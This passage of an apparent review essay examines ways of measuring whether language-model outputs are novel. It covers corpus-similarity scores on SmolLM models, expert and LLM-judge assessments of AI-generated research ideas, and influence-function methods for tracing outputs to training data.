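| Factual questions | The benchmark's answers | Below 1 for most models, above 1 for the larger SmolLM2 base model |
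| Rewriting | Dolma passages | About 1 for SmolLM, below 1 for tuned SmolLM2 |

Mathematics answers were closer to the corpus than answers to factual questions, relative to what people wrote for the same task. This is to be expected, since a school problem usually has one method, which leaves a correct answer little room to differ. On the benchmarks, the smaller SmolLM2 models mostly scored as more novel than the larger ones, which is relevant to a wider disagreement about model size.

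The result for writing without context is harder to interpret. Davydov and colleagues take it to mean that models draw on their training data over much longer spans than word matching had shown, because the similarity stayed above the human level even at 500 tokens. But the human baseline, Reddit posts, may be a poor match for the training data. According to Hugging Face, the SmolLM corpus consists of educational web pages, educational Python code and Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by another language model. A model that chooses its own subject will probably write in the style of that material, so its text will look closer to the corpus than Reddit posts do, even if it copies no particular passage. The comparison is fairer when model and person continue the same document, and the gap nearly disappears in that case.

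Incoherent text could also distort the open-ended results, because it is far in meaning from all of the training data. Davydov and colleagues read 50 unprompted outputs from each SmolLM2 model and removed the incoherent ones, up to eight per model. The trends stayed the same.

### The swallowed-gum answers

One TruthfulQA question asks what happens if you swallow gum. The benchmark's reference answer is that it will pass through your digestive system. The larger SmolLM2 base model answered that swallowing gum is not harmful, and its answer got a calibrated similarity of 4.88. The tuned version answered that gum can cause a blockage and that it's best to avoid swallowing it, especially with a digestive condition. That answer's similarity was 0.51, so by this measure it was much more novel than the human answer. Davydov and colleagues count both models' answers as correct.

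The tuned answer is the less accurate of the two. According to Mayo Clinic's *Swallowing gum*, swallowed gum generally isn't harmful and leaves the body in the stool, although on very rare occasions large amounts combined with constipation have blocked children's intestines. Nemours' *What Happens to Swallowed Gum?* also describes blockage as rare. The tuned model mentioned blockage without the conditions that lead to it and didn't say that gum usually passes through the body. The warning also isn't new in any ordinary sense, since both medical sites give it. This doesn't prove that the warning was in SmolLM2's corpus, but a score of 0.51 is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

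The base model's 4.88 is also odd. An average of cosines can't exceed 1, so a ratio of 4.88 would require the human answers to average at most about 0.2. The cause may be a step described in *ColBERT* (2020), which pads any query shorter than 32 tokens with placeholder tokens. Each placeholder gets an embedding and adds its best match to the total. Suppose an answer has eight real tokens and all 32 matches average 0.9. Dividing the total by 32 gives 0.9, but dividing it by eight gives 3.6. Davydov and colleagues divide by the number of query tokens ColBERT uses, which could mean either number.

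If the paper counted only real tokens, short answers would look close to the corpus merely because they are short. Its printed examples fit this explanation. The two highest scores belong to answers of four and five words, and both tuned answers to the same questions are much longer. To check the baseline, the paper replaced the reference answers with the longest alternatives that the benchmark accepts, and the tuned models still scored as more novel than the base models. But this changes only the number that scores are divided by, so it can't correct for the length of a model's own answer.

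Nearly identical answers can also get very different scores. Asked how long a car at half of 60 miles per hour takes to cover 480 miles, the base and tuned models both divided 60 by 2 and 480 by 30, in almost the same words. Yet the base model's answer scored 1.31 and the tuned model's 0.73. A median over hundreds of answers smooths out such differences, but a single score is weak evidence about a single output.

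### How firm the tuning result is

For SmolLM2, the tuned models' outputs were further from the corpus than the base models' outputs on all three benchmarks. This agrees with Padmakumar and colleagues, who found that tuning made wording more original, and conflicts with Lu and colleagues. For the older SmolLM models, TruthfulQA was the only benchmark on which the difference was statistically significant at every length. When the SmolLM2 models wrote without context, the tuned models' outputs were no further from the corpus than the base models' outputs at 500 tokens.

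The index covers the pretraining corpus but not the sample conversations used in tuning. One TruthfulQA question asks the model how many people are in its family. The tuned model apologised and explained that, as an AI, it has no personal experiences, which scored 0.52. Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that such replies come from behaviour that developers explicitly taught during tuning. This stock reply counted as novel because its source was missing from the index. The base model answered "I have no comment", which scored 4.18. The usual prompt for this benchmark includes that phrase as a sample answer, so the model probably copied it.

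Some comparisons also rest on few answers. The 360-million-parameter SmolLM solved only 20 mathematics problems as a base model and 15 after tuning, and the larger SmolLM solved 63 in each version. The larger SmolLM2 solved 394 before tuning and 649 after. Each model solves a different set of problems, so two medians can differ partly because they are calculated from different problems.

Davydov and colleagues also compared their scores with human judgement. They took the 149 TruthfulQA questions that both versions of the larger SmolLM2 had answered correctly and showed one person each pair of answers in random order. The person's choice of the more novel or creative answer agreed with the score 83% of the time. This is encouraging, but the person couldn't see the corpus and may have preferred the longer, more detailed answer.

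All of these results depend on how a learned model measures similarity. "Gum is harmful" and "gum is not harmful" have the same subject and nearly the same words. If an embedding model places them close together, an output that contradicts every document in the corpus will count as a near copy. But if it places them far apart, adding "not" to a copied sentence will make it look new.

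## The view that novelty is what experts cannot trace to earlier work

Measures of wording and meaning compare passages of text, but the same research idea can be stated in a title, a page or a long paper. Two proposals can also share nearly all their vocabulary and differ only in the one step that makes one of them worth trying. Some researchers therefore count an idea as new if experts in the field look for a precedent and find none. The experts search the published literature, so this method doesn't require access to the training data, which developers of commercial models keep private.

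Experts can recognise an old method under a new name, which software often fails to do. In *Navigating Ideation Space*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained three embedding models on the citations among 259,340 AI papers: one for the problem a paper addresses, one for its method and one for its findings. Their program splits an idea into parts, finds the paper closest to each part and turns the distances into a novelty score. One test idea was to combine conflicting sources by "probabilistic opinion pooling". Statisticians have long used this technique under the name linear opinion pooling, but the closest method the program found was in a 2015 paper on a different technique. The program gave the idea 9.79 for novelty, while experts, who recognised a known technique in a new setting, gave it 5.67 out of 10.

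Anyone can check a precedent by reading the two documents side by side, but there is no similar way to check that no precedent exists, because an expert who finds nothing may have missed one. Experts' verdicts therefore depend on how long they search and on the instructions they are given.

### A blind comparison of model and human ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large experiment of this kind in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Each researcher chose one of seven topics, such as bias or factual accuracy, and had ten days to write one idea for a new way of prompting language models. Si and colleagues chose prompting because such projects need little computing hardware. Each writer received $300, and the five whose ideas scored best received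 another $1,000.

A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, supplied one idea on the same topic as each human idea. The program retrieved up to 120 related papers, then had the model write 4,000 short ideas per topic, with the titles and abstracts of ten of those papers in each prompt. Removing near-duplicates left only about 200 ideas per topic. The model expanded these into full proposals and ranked them in a five-round tournament, comparing two at a time. The winners went to the reviewers. For a third group, Si chose the best proposals by hand.

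To keep reviewers from recognising the model by its prose, all the writers, human and machine, followed the same template, and a language model then rewrote every proposal in one style. When experts in a small test tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones, they were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. In the main experiment, 79 reviewers who did not know where any proposal came from scored novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality from 1 to 10. Each proposal received two to four reviews, for a total of 298. Some reviewers had also written ideas, but nobody reviewed their own. Altogether, 104 people took part.

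The reviewers rated the model's ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84. The ideas Si had chosen by hand scored 5.81. The difference remained significant when the researchers tested it after averaging the reviews of each idea, and when they compared the scores each reviewer gave to the two kinds of idea. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but differences that small could be due to chance.

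The human baseline was weaker than the word "expert" suggests. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and they spent 5.5 hours on it on average. They ranked it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas, so it was close to a typical idea for them. The model's ideas, by contrast, were the ones it ranked highest out of thousands. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model could match the work those researchers would choose to spend a year on.

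### Looking for the source

Some reviewers checked the literature, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to an existing paper to explain why an idea was not new. But the average review took 32 minutes, including the time spent writing justifications for several scores.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to presume plagiarism and look for the source. Of the 50 documents the experts examined, 36 were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi had generated with Si's program, on topics from the experts' own specialities. Four were proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes complete machine-learning papers. The experts considered only earlier work available by April 2024, the training cutoff of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

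The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the proposed methods matched those of one or two earlier papers point by point, a 4 meant that much of the proposal came from two or three earlier papers without credit, and a 1 meant that it was completely original. They gave a 4 or a 5 to 18 of the 50 documents (36%). Two documents received a 1. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the source papers' authors, though they could not reach all of them. The authors confirmed 12 cases (24% of all documents), seven of which had scored a 5. The confirmed cases included two of the four examples from Si and colleagues and three of the ten papers by The AI Scientist.

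One of the examples was a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a method for estimating how reliable a language model's answers are. Each of its steps corresponds to a step in *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper, but the proposal uses different terms. For example, its "resonance graph" is the paper's weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. The researchers who wrote the paper confirmed the match, which the reviewers in the earlier experiment had not noticed.

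The instruction probably accounts for much of this difference. A reviewer who has to score an idea's novelty assumes it is an honest proposal and considers it new unless something similar comes to mind. Gupta and Pruthi's experts assumed the opposite, so they kept looking when they met an unfamiliar term, and they had to name the paper they thought was the source. Reviewers scoring novelty tend to miss sources, but experts told to look for one may exaggerate resemblances. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by two points or more. Asking them corrects some of this bias, although people may also be quick to see their own work in somebody else's.

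The experiment had no human baseline, so it is unclear whether 24% is high for proposals at this stage. Ideas that researchers think up in a few hours may also resemble published work when experts search for their sources with the same suspicion. The sample was small enough that, even if the 50 documents were chosen at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. Still, the two confirmed cases among the four published examples show that high novelty scores from blind reviewers don't rule out copying.

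Si's program had a plagiarism filter, which removed only about 1% of the proposals. For each proposal, a language model searched Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and collected up to 100 results. It compared the proposal with the ten most relevant papers and discarded the proposal if any of them was substantially the same. To find out why the filter missed so much, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 published papers as new proposals and tested several detectors on these proposals.

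| Detector | Disguised copies it caught |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the source paper supplied | 89% |
| GPT-4o, searching Semantic Scholar | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching Semantic Scholar | 51% |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from memory | 1% |
| OpenScholar, a search system with 45 million papers (36 copies tested) | 0% |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker (36 copies tested) | 0% |

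The models could usually recognise a copy when given the source, so the main difficulty was finding it. GPT-4o scored higher from memory, possibly because it had written the copies. Tracing a generated idea is harder than this test, because the idea may combine several papers, whereas each disguised proposal came from only one.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

A reviewer who reads only a proposal has to guess how the project will turn out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned ideas from their first experiment to researchers, who had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished, 19 with a human idea and 24 with an AI idea, and they spent 103 hours on average. A panel of 58 reviewers then wrote 181 reviews, scoring the papers and code without knowing where the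 ideas came from. The table shows the scores of the same 43 ideas as proposals and as finished projects.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: project | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

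The AI ideas lost 1.05 points for novelty and 1.98 overall, while the human ideas lost 0.01 and 0.63. The finished human projects scored slightly higher than the AI projects on every measure, but none of those differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted each idea once. The AI ideas therefore lost their lead in novelty, but the experiment doesn't show that the human ideas were more novel.

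The researchers who carried out the ideas could change details such as datasets and baselines, but not the proposed method. An idea's relation to the earlier literature therefore stayed the same, and its novelty score fell because reviewers knew more or judged differently. A finished paper may make a vague proposal definite enough to compare with existing methods. Disappointing results may also lower every score, including novelty. This second explanation is plausible because, in the first experiment, reviewers who found an idea exciting also tended to call it novel (a correlation of 0.72).

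The reviewers' comments partly support this. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the projects commented much more on results, missing comparisons and the design of the experiments. Some AI ideas also promised more than anyone could deliver in three months. Six of them proposed to have people evaluate the results, and the researchers replaced this with automatic scoring to save time and money. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas still lost significantly more than the human ideas.

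Both experiments were about prompting methods and used ideas from a model released in 2024, so they are weak evidence about other fields or newer models' ideas.

### How far experts agree

If two experts give the same idea very different novelty scores, at least one of them has probably misjudged how new it is. Liu, Shen and colleagues measured how closely reviewers agreed on the 98 human and AI ideas from the 2024 experiment. Two reviewers of the same idea gave it the same novelty score in 19.6% of cases and came within one point in 49.1%. On average, their scores were 1.8 points apart.

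These figures don't allow for agreement by chance, which is common when most scores fall near the middle of the scale. Krippendorff's alpha does. It is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between scores for the same idea, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement one would expect if the same scores were shuffled among the ideas. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

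Suppose two reviewers give one idea a 4 and a 6, and two reviewers give another idea a 6 and an 8. One common version of alpha measures disagreement by the squared difference between scores. Within each idea the squared difference is 4, so *D*ₒ is 4. The four scores form six pairs, whose squared differences (4, 4, 16, 0, 4 and 4) average 5.33. Alpha is then 1 − 4/5.33, or 0.25. For the 98 real ideas, this version of alpha was 0.258, and a second version, which uses only the order of the scores, was 0.236.

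Liu, Shen and colleagues argue that this disagreement limits how well any automatic judge can do. Their program's scores had a correlation of 0.37 with the experts' average scores, which they describe as close to the practical upper limit. The limit is probably higher. If each expert's score is the shared opinion of the field plus an independent error, alpha estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the shared opinion. A judge that always gave the shared opinion would then have a correlation of √0.258, or about 0.51, with a single expert.

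Averaging the scores of several experts cancels some of their errors. With *k* experts, the share of variation due to their shared opinion rises to *k*α/(1 + (*k* − 1)α). This share is 0.41 for two experts and 0.51 for three. The square roots give upper limits of 0.64 and 0.71. Each idea in the experiment had two to four reviewers, so a program that scores 0.37 is well short of the limit. The best language model that Liu, Shen and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2, reached 0.425.

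Low agreement between experts makes a single expert's score nearly useless for deciding whether a particular idea is new. It affects comparisons between groups less, because independent errors cancel out over 49 ideas. Errors that the experts share don't cancel out, however many experts there are. If none of them knows the paper that a proposal came from, they will all score it too high, and they may agree with one another.

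Proposals may also be harder to judge than finished papers. In the 2024 experiment, Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to pick out the top and bottom quarter of the ideas, and checked whether the other half placed those ideas the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same test gave 71.9% for papers about language models submitted to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference with public reviews.

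### Language models as judges of novelty

Expert reviewing is slow and expensive, so many developers of systems that generate research ideas use another language model to judge how novel the ideas are. In the 2024 experiment, the best such judge agreed with the expert reviewers' ranking 53.3% of the time. The automated reviewer built into The AI Scientist agreed 43.3% of the time, worse than guessing. Researchers later tested newer models on many more ideas.

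Schopf and Färber (2026, *Is this Idea Novel?*) built a benchmark called RINoBench from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers scored novelty separately. They kept papers whose novelty scores differed by at most one point, and after further checks had 1,381 ideas. They converted the scores to a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). Each model received an idea, a summary of the scale, and the titles and abstracts of related work that the paper cited, about 25 on average. It had to give a score and a justification.

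Schopf and Färber measured accuracy by macro-F1. For each of the five scores, one calculates what share of the ideas the model gave that score were scored correctly, and what share of the ideas that should have that score the model identified. The harmonic mean of the two shares is the F1 for that score, and macro-F1 is the average of the five F1s. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best model, GPT-5, got 17.2. A program that picked scores at random would get about 18.5, judging by how many of the 277 test ideas had each score.

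The models' scores were off by about one point on average on the five-point scale. Even the best models, which were off by 0.93 points, did worse than a program that gave every idea a 3, which would be off by 0.86. Most of the models' scores were 3s and 4s. None of the seven models correctly identified any of the 15 ideas that reviewers considered not novel at all, and this error matters most to anyone who uses a model to filter out copies.

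The justifications were much better than the scores. GPT-5 mentioned about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. It rarely made up a claim about earlier work. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the justifications, so these figures are less certain than the scores. The results suggest that models can list how an idea resembles and differs from earlier work but don't weigh these points as reviewers do.

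The next benchmark, RQ-Bench, compares questions that models propose with questions that researchers actually pursued. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, collected 746 recent computer-science papers. Language models identified the earlier work that had shaped each paper and the gaps in that work that the paper tried to fill. Gemini 3.1 Pro then worded the papers' research questions, 1,434 in all. People checked 50 of these and agreed that the papers addressed every one. Six models, given only the earlier work, then wrote five questions for each case. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored every question from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well it addressed a gap.

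GPT-5.5 was the strongest question writer. When the judges scored each question separately, both rated the least obvious of GPT-5.5's five questions above the authors' question in 27% of cases. When they saw all the questions together, this rose to 49%. Part of the advantage comes from giving GPT-5.5 five attempts, since the highest of five uncertain scores will often beat a single one. Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore had two experts compare GPT-5.5's best question with the authors' question in 50 cases, without knowing which was which.

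| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The two experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, but each agreed with any one model judge in only 22% to 40%. A bias toward its own style can't explain Gemini's verdicts, because Gemini worded the authors' questions itself. The comparison involved only two experts and one criterion, non-obviousness. The authors' questions also had the benefit of hindsight, since Gemini wrote them after reading the finished papers.

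The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to one background paper. Gemini had not taken this into account when it scored novelty, but it could detect the problem when instructed to look for it. On a 0-to-3 scale for dependence on a single source, it gave GPT-5.5's questions 1.35 and the authors' questions 0.47. Embeddings missed the problem too. The authors' questions were slightly closer in meaning to the background papers than the models' questions were, so a semantic novelty score would also have favoured the models.

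### Verdicts that change with the prompt

A judge that disagrees with experts might still be useful if it were consistent, because developers could measure its bias and correct for it. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues reported in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (October 2026) that model judges are not consistent. They tested six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on papers submitted to the 2026 meeting of ICLR. They counted a paper as novel if it was among the best-rated tenth in its area, most of its reviewers praised its originality and none disputed it. For the less novel group they reversed all these conditions. This gave 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 154 ideas, each in a single attempt with no access to the literature, and assumed that each was less novel than the human idea they paired it with.

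The judges did better here than on RINoBench, partly because separating the two extremes is easier than choosing among RINoBench's five grades. On the human ideas, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a macro-F1 of 80.5, and the weakest reached 60.7.

Small changes to the instructions had large effects. One prompt told the judge that reviewers at a leading AI conference had found only one of two ideas novel, and asked which one. Another didn't mention the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. On pairs of one human and one generated idea, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 points lower with the second prompt, and it changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. On pairs of human ideas, the same change shifted GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21. Testing on human ideas alone would therefore have made GPT-5.4 seem less sensitive to the prompt than Claude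 Opus 4.6.

The accuracy figures depend on the assumption that the generated ideas were less novel. To test this, a computer science professor spent about five hours comparing 30 pairs, including 25 that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong, without knowing the source of either idea. The professor judged the human idea more novel every time. In the 2024 experiment, reviewers had rated the model's ideas as more novel than human ones. The two results are compatible because the human ideas in that experiment were a few hours' work, whereas the ones the professor saw came from the best-rated papers at a major conference.

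The finding of instability doesn't depend on the assumption, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. The two prompts may ask slightly different questions, since reviewers can be mistaken about what is novel, but that would explain an occasional change of verdict much better than a change on more than half of the pairs.

The usual remedies helped little. Sternlicht and colleagues gave the judges five abstracts of related work, which improved some of them by up to 16 points and made no difference to others. One judge had correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but after reading papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing ingredients. Reducing how much a judge reasoned before answering lowered its score by at most 7 points, and some judges improved. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could search the web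 without limit, yet it scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with only the five abstracts and cost ten times as much. Two programs that other researchers had designed to judge novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

Developers often use such judges to show that one idea generator is better than another. Sternlicht and colleagues tried this with pairs of generators from the same family, one stronger and one weaker. Changing only the judge's prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and changed the stronger generator's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. To show that a new system produces more novel ideas, developers therefore need either expert judges or a margin larger than a change of prompt can produce.

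## The view that novelty is independence from particular training examples

An expert who finds a precedent shows that somebody had the idea first, but not that the model got it from that source. A search that finds matching words or meanings has the same weakness.

If novelty is independence from particular training examples, an output is novel when the model would still have produced it with any one example removed from its training data. A model that answers "21" when asked to work out (7 − 4) × 7 would almost certainly give the same answer if any one web page containing the sum were deleted, so the answer counts as the model's own work. A paraphrase of an argument from one obscure blog post counts as a copy if the model would never have written the argument without that post.

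Researchers in data attribution try to answer such questions, mostly to debug models, choose training data or decide how to pay the people who supplied it. Few set out to measure novelty, but applying Kronfeldner's causal test to a model would require their methods.

### The leave-one-out effect

The most direct way to test whether an example mattered is to train the model again without it. The output one wants to explain is the query, *q*. Let θ stand for the model's parameters after training on the whole corpus, and θ′ for its parameters after training on everything except one example, *z*. The leave-one-out effect of *z* on *q* is

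effect(*z*, *q*) = *L*(*q*, θ′) − *L*(*q*, θ),

where *L* is the loss, −ln of the probability the model gives to *q*. A positive effect means that the output became less likely without *z*. If its probability fell from 30% to 1%, for example, the loss would rise from 1.2 to 4.6, an effect of 3.4.

Measuring the effect of removing each training example would take at least one training run per example, and usually more, because training involves chance. As a check, *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 passages from a training set of only 1,024. Repeating this with 50 random starting points took 2,550 training runs.

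### From retraining to a formula

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from the trained model alone. Statisticians devised it in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017. The derivation here follows *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026).

Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over *n* examples as small as possible. At that minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. The gradient, written ∇*L*, is the list of slopes that give the change in the loss for a small change in each parameter. Now give one example *z* a small extra weight ε. The minimum moves slightly, and at the new minimum the total gradient is zero again:

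(1/*n*) Σ ∇*L*(*z*ᵢ) + ε∇*L*(*z*) = 0.

Setting ε to −1/*n* cancels the weight that *z* had in the average, which is the same as deleting it.

As ε changes, the parameters have to move to keep this sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε gives *H*(dθ/dε) + ∇*L*(*z*) = 0, so

dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).

*H* is the Hessian, a table of how fast each slope changes as each parameter moves. For a model with one parameter it is a single number, the curvature of the loss, and multiplying by *H*⁻¹ means dividing by that number. A parameter at the bottom of a steep valley therefore moves less than one at the bottom of a shallow valley. Multiplying by the query's gradient converts the change in parameters into a change in the query's loss, and multiplying by −1/*n* gives the effect of deletion:

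influence(*z*, *q*) = (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

A model with one parameter shows how good the estimate is. The model predicts the same number θ every time, and its loss on a number *z* is ½(*z* − θ)². Training it on 2, 4 and 9 sets θ to their mean, 5, so its loss on the query 6 is 0.5. Without the 9, the mean is 3 and the loss is 4.5. The true leave-one-out effect of the 9 is therefore 4.5 − 0.5 = 4.

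The slope of the loss on any number is θ minus that number, so it is −4 for the 9 and −1 for the query. The curvature is 1. The influence function estimates the effect as (1/3) × (−1) × (−4) = 1.33, a third of the true effect.

The formula's estimate is too low because it treats two curved relationships as linear. It gives a fall in θ of 4/3, to 3.67, whereas retraining lowers θ by 4/2, to 3, because the formula still divides by three although only two numbers are left. It also uses a constant rate of 1 for the rise in the query's loss as θ falls, but the rate increases to 3 by the time θ reaches 3. Correcting only the first error would raise the estimate to 2, and correcting both gives 4. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) corrects only the second error, by adding a term for the curvature of the query's loss. Here that term is ½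 × 1.33² = 0.89, which raises the estimate to 2.22.

Both errors shrink as the training set grows. If it held a thousand copies of each number, deleting one 9 would lower θ by 4/2,999 instead of the predicted 4/3,000. For one document among billions of tokens, the main problem is that neural networks violate the formula's assumptions. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that the formula assumes training ended at a true minimum, with the loss curving upward in every direction. Developers usually stop earlier, and a real network's loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions. The usual fixes make the formula possible to calculate but take its result further from the leave-one-out effect.

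### What the approximations drop

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. GPT-2's smallest version has about 125 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 16 quadrillion entries, and so methods for language models replace it with something smaller.

| Method | What it uses in place of the Hessian | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing | All curvature, so it only measures how well two gradients line up |
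| TrackStar | Average products of pairs of gradient entries, over training examples and queries | The loss's actual curvature, to which these averages are only loosely related |
| K-FAC | For each layer of the network, one small table for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs | Interactions between layers, and any link between a layer's inputs and its output gradients |
| EK-FAC | The same tables, with their scale corrected by another pass over the data | Interactions between layers, and some detail within each layer |

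Sindlinger and colleagues also compress the gradients and scale each to the same length, which turns the score into a cosine similarity. The scaling prevents a few examples with very large gradients from dominating. The scores can still rank examples, but they no longer estimate how much the loss would change.

This still takes a lot of computation, because each training document needs its own gradient. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that ranking the whole corpus for one query takes about as much computation as training the model. Most studies therefore score only a sample. In 2025, Davydov and colleagues knew of only one study that had scored an entire pretraining corpus. Sampling limits claims of novelty because it can show that an influential example exists but not that none does.

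### Facts and procedures

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, using EK-FAC on models with up to about 50 billion parameters. According to Ruis and colleagues, the study found that larger models relied on training text that was more abstractly related to the output than the text smaller models relied on. Sindlinger and colleagues stress that it also found that surface features of the text drove the influence scores more than its meaning did. Both observations come from reading the top-ranked documents, without retraining models to check the scores.

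Ruis and colleagues used the method to ask whether models reason by retrieving answers. They took two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) sampled from the data both had trained on. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 mathematical ones, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points or simple linear equations.

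The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared in those documents, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. Individual documents also had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones, after allowing for how much information each answer contained.

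A document that influenced the answer to one slope question usually influenced the others to a similar degree, even though the questions used different numbers. This was not true of the factual questions. Many of the most influential documents for the mathematical questions contained a formula or computer code for the procedure, and code was much more common among them than in the training data as a whole. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many documents and were not looking up answers.

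By the independence test, a sum the model works out is more novel than a fact it recalls, even though both answers may be in the corpus. The evidence is limited, though, because for most of the larger model's factual questions, the answer was not among the top 500 documents either. The sample was a small part of the corpus, so the documents from which the model learned those facts may have been missing. Another limitation is that Ruis and colleagues computed the documents' gradients on the base models but used instruction-tuned versions to write the answers.

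They tested the method by retraining, though only on fine-tuning data. Removing the highest-scoring documents lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reasoning and reading questions significantly more than removing the same number at random.

### Testing the scores by removing data

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores find the data that taught a model something. They removed every sentence they could find that showed a particular grammatical pattern or supported a particular fact, and trained one model with those sentences and one without. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences had presumably taught it. They then scored a sample of 5 million sentences and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked for each query were among the removed sentences.

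The models used the GPT-2 architecture and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. In the grammar tests, the model had to give a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. In the fact tests, it had to rank the right answer first among several in three different phrasings. The comparison method was BM25, a standard keyword search that favours sentences sharing rare words with the query. The table gives results for the largest training sets.

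| What they removed | Accuracy before and after removal | Removed sentences in the top ten, best influence method | BM25 compared with that method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 75%, 50% | 30% | Better, at 100% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 86%, 54% | 51% | Worse |
| "There are" with a quantity word ("There are few cars") | 98%, 91% | 86% | Worse |
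| Questions such as "Which girls ran?" | 59%, 45% | 50% | About equal |
| Facts, in a corpus of openly licensed text | 19%, 15% | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 21%, 17% | 26% | Worse |

The influence scores did much better than chance, which would rarely pick out the removed sentences for any one fact because they were a tiny share of the sample. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity was usually weakest. But most of the top ten sentences for facts and for reflexives came from outside the removed set.

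BM25 scores perfectly on reflexives because of how the test works. Sindlinger and colleagues isolate the pattern by subtracting each sentence's score for the wrong version of the query from its score for the right one. For "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", this leaves only the word that differs, and the researchers had built the removed set by searching for such words. The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves a search for "France", which returns sentences about France whether or not they mention Paris. BM25 improved substantially on facts when the researchers ranked sentences by the right version alone.

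Some apparent misses may be correct. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but could still help a model learn which pronoun agrees with "boy". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, and 19% mentioned both. Some of these were short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because scaling the gradients to equal length gives a single name in a short sentence more weight. The researchers also checked the filter for the "Which girls ran?" pattern by hand and found that only 62% of the sentences it caught were right and that it missed 38% of those it should have caught. They trained each model only once.

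The subtraction is also a problem for measuring novelty, because a story or a research idea has no minimally different wrong version to subtract. Without the subtraction, the rankings changed little for "there are" sentences, "Which girls ran?" questions and facts, but became much worse for reflexives and "anymore" sentences.

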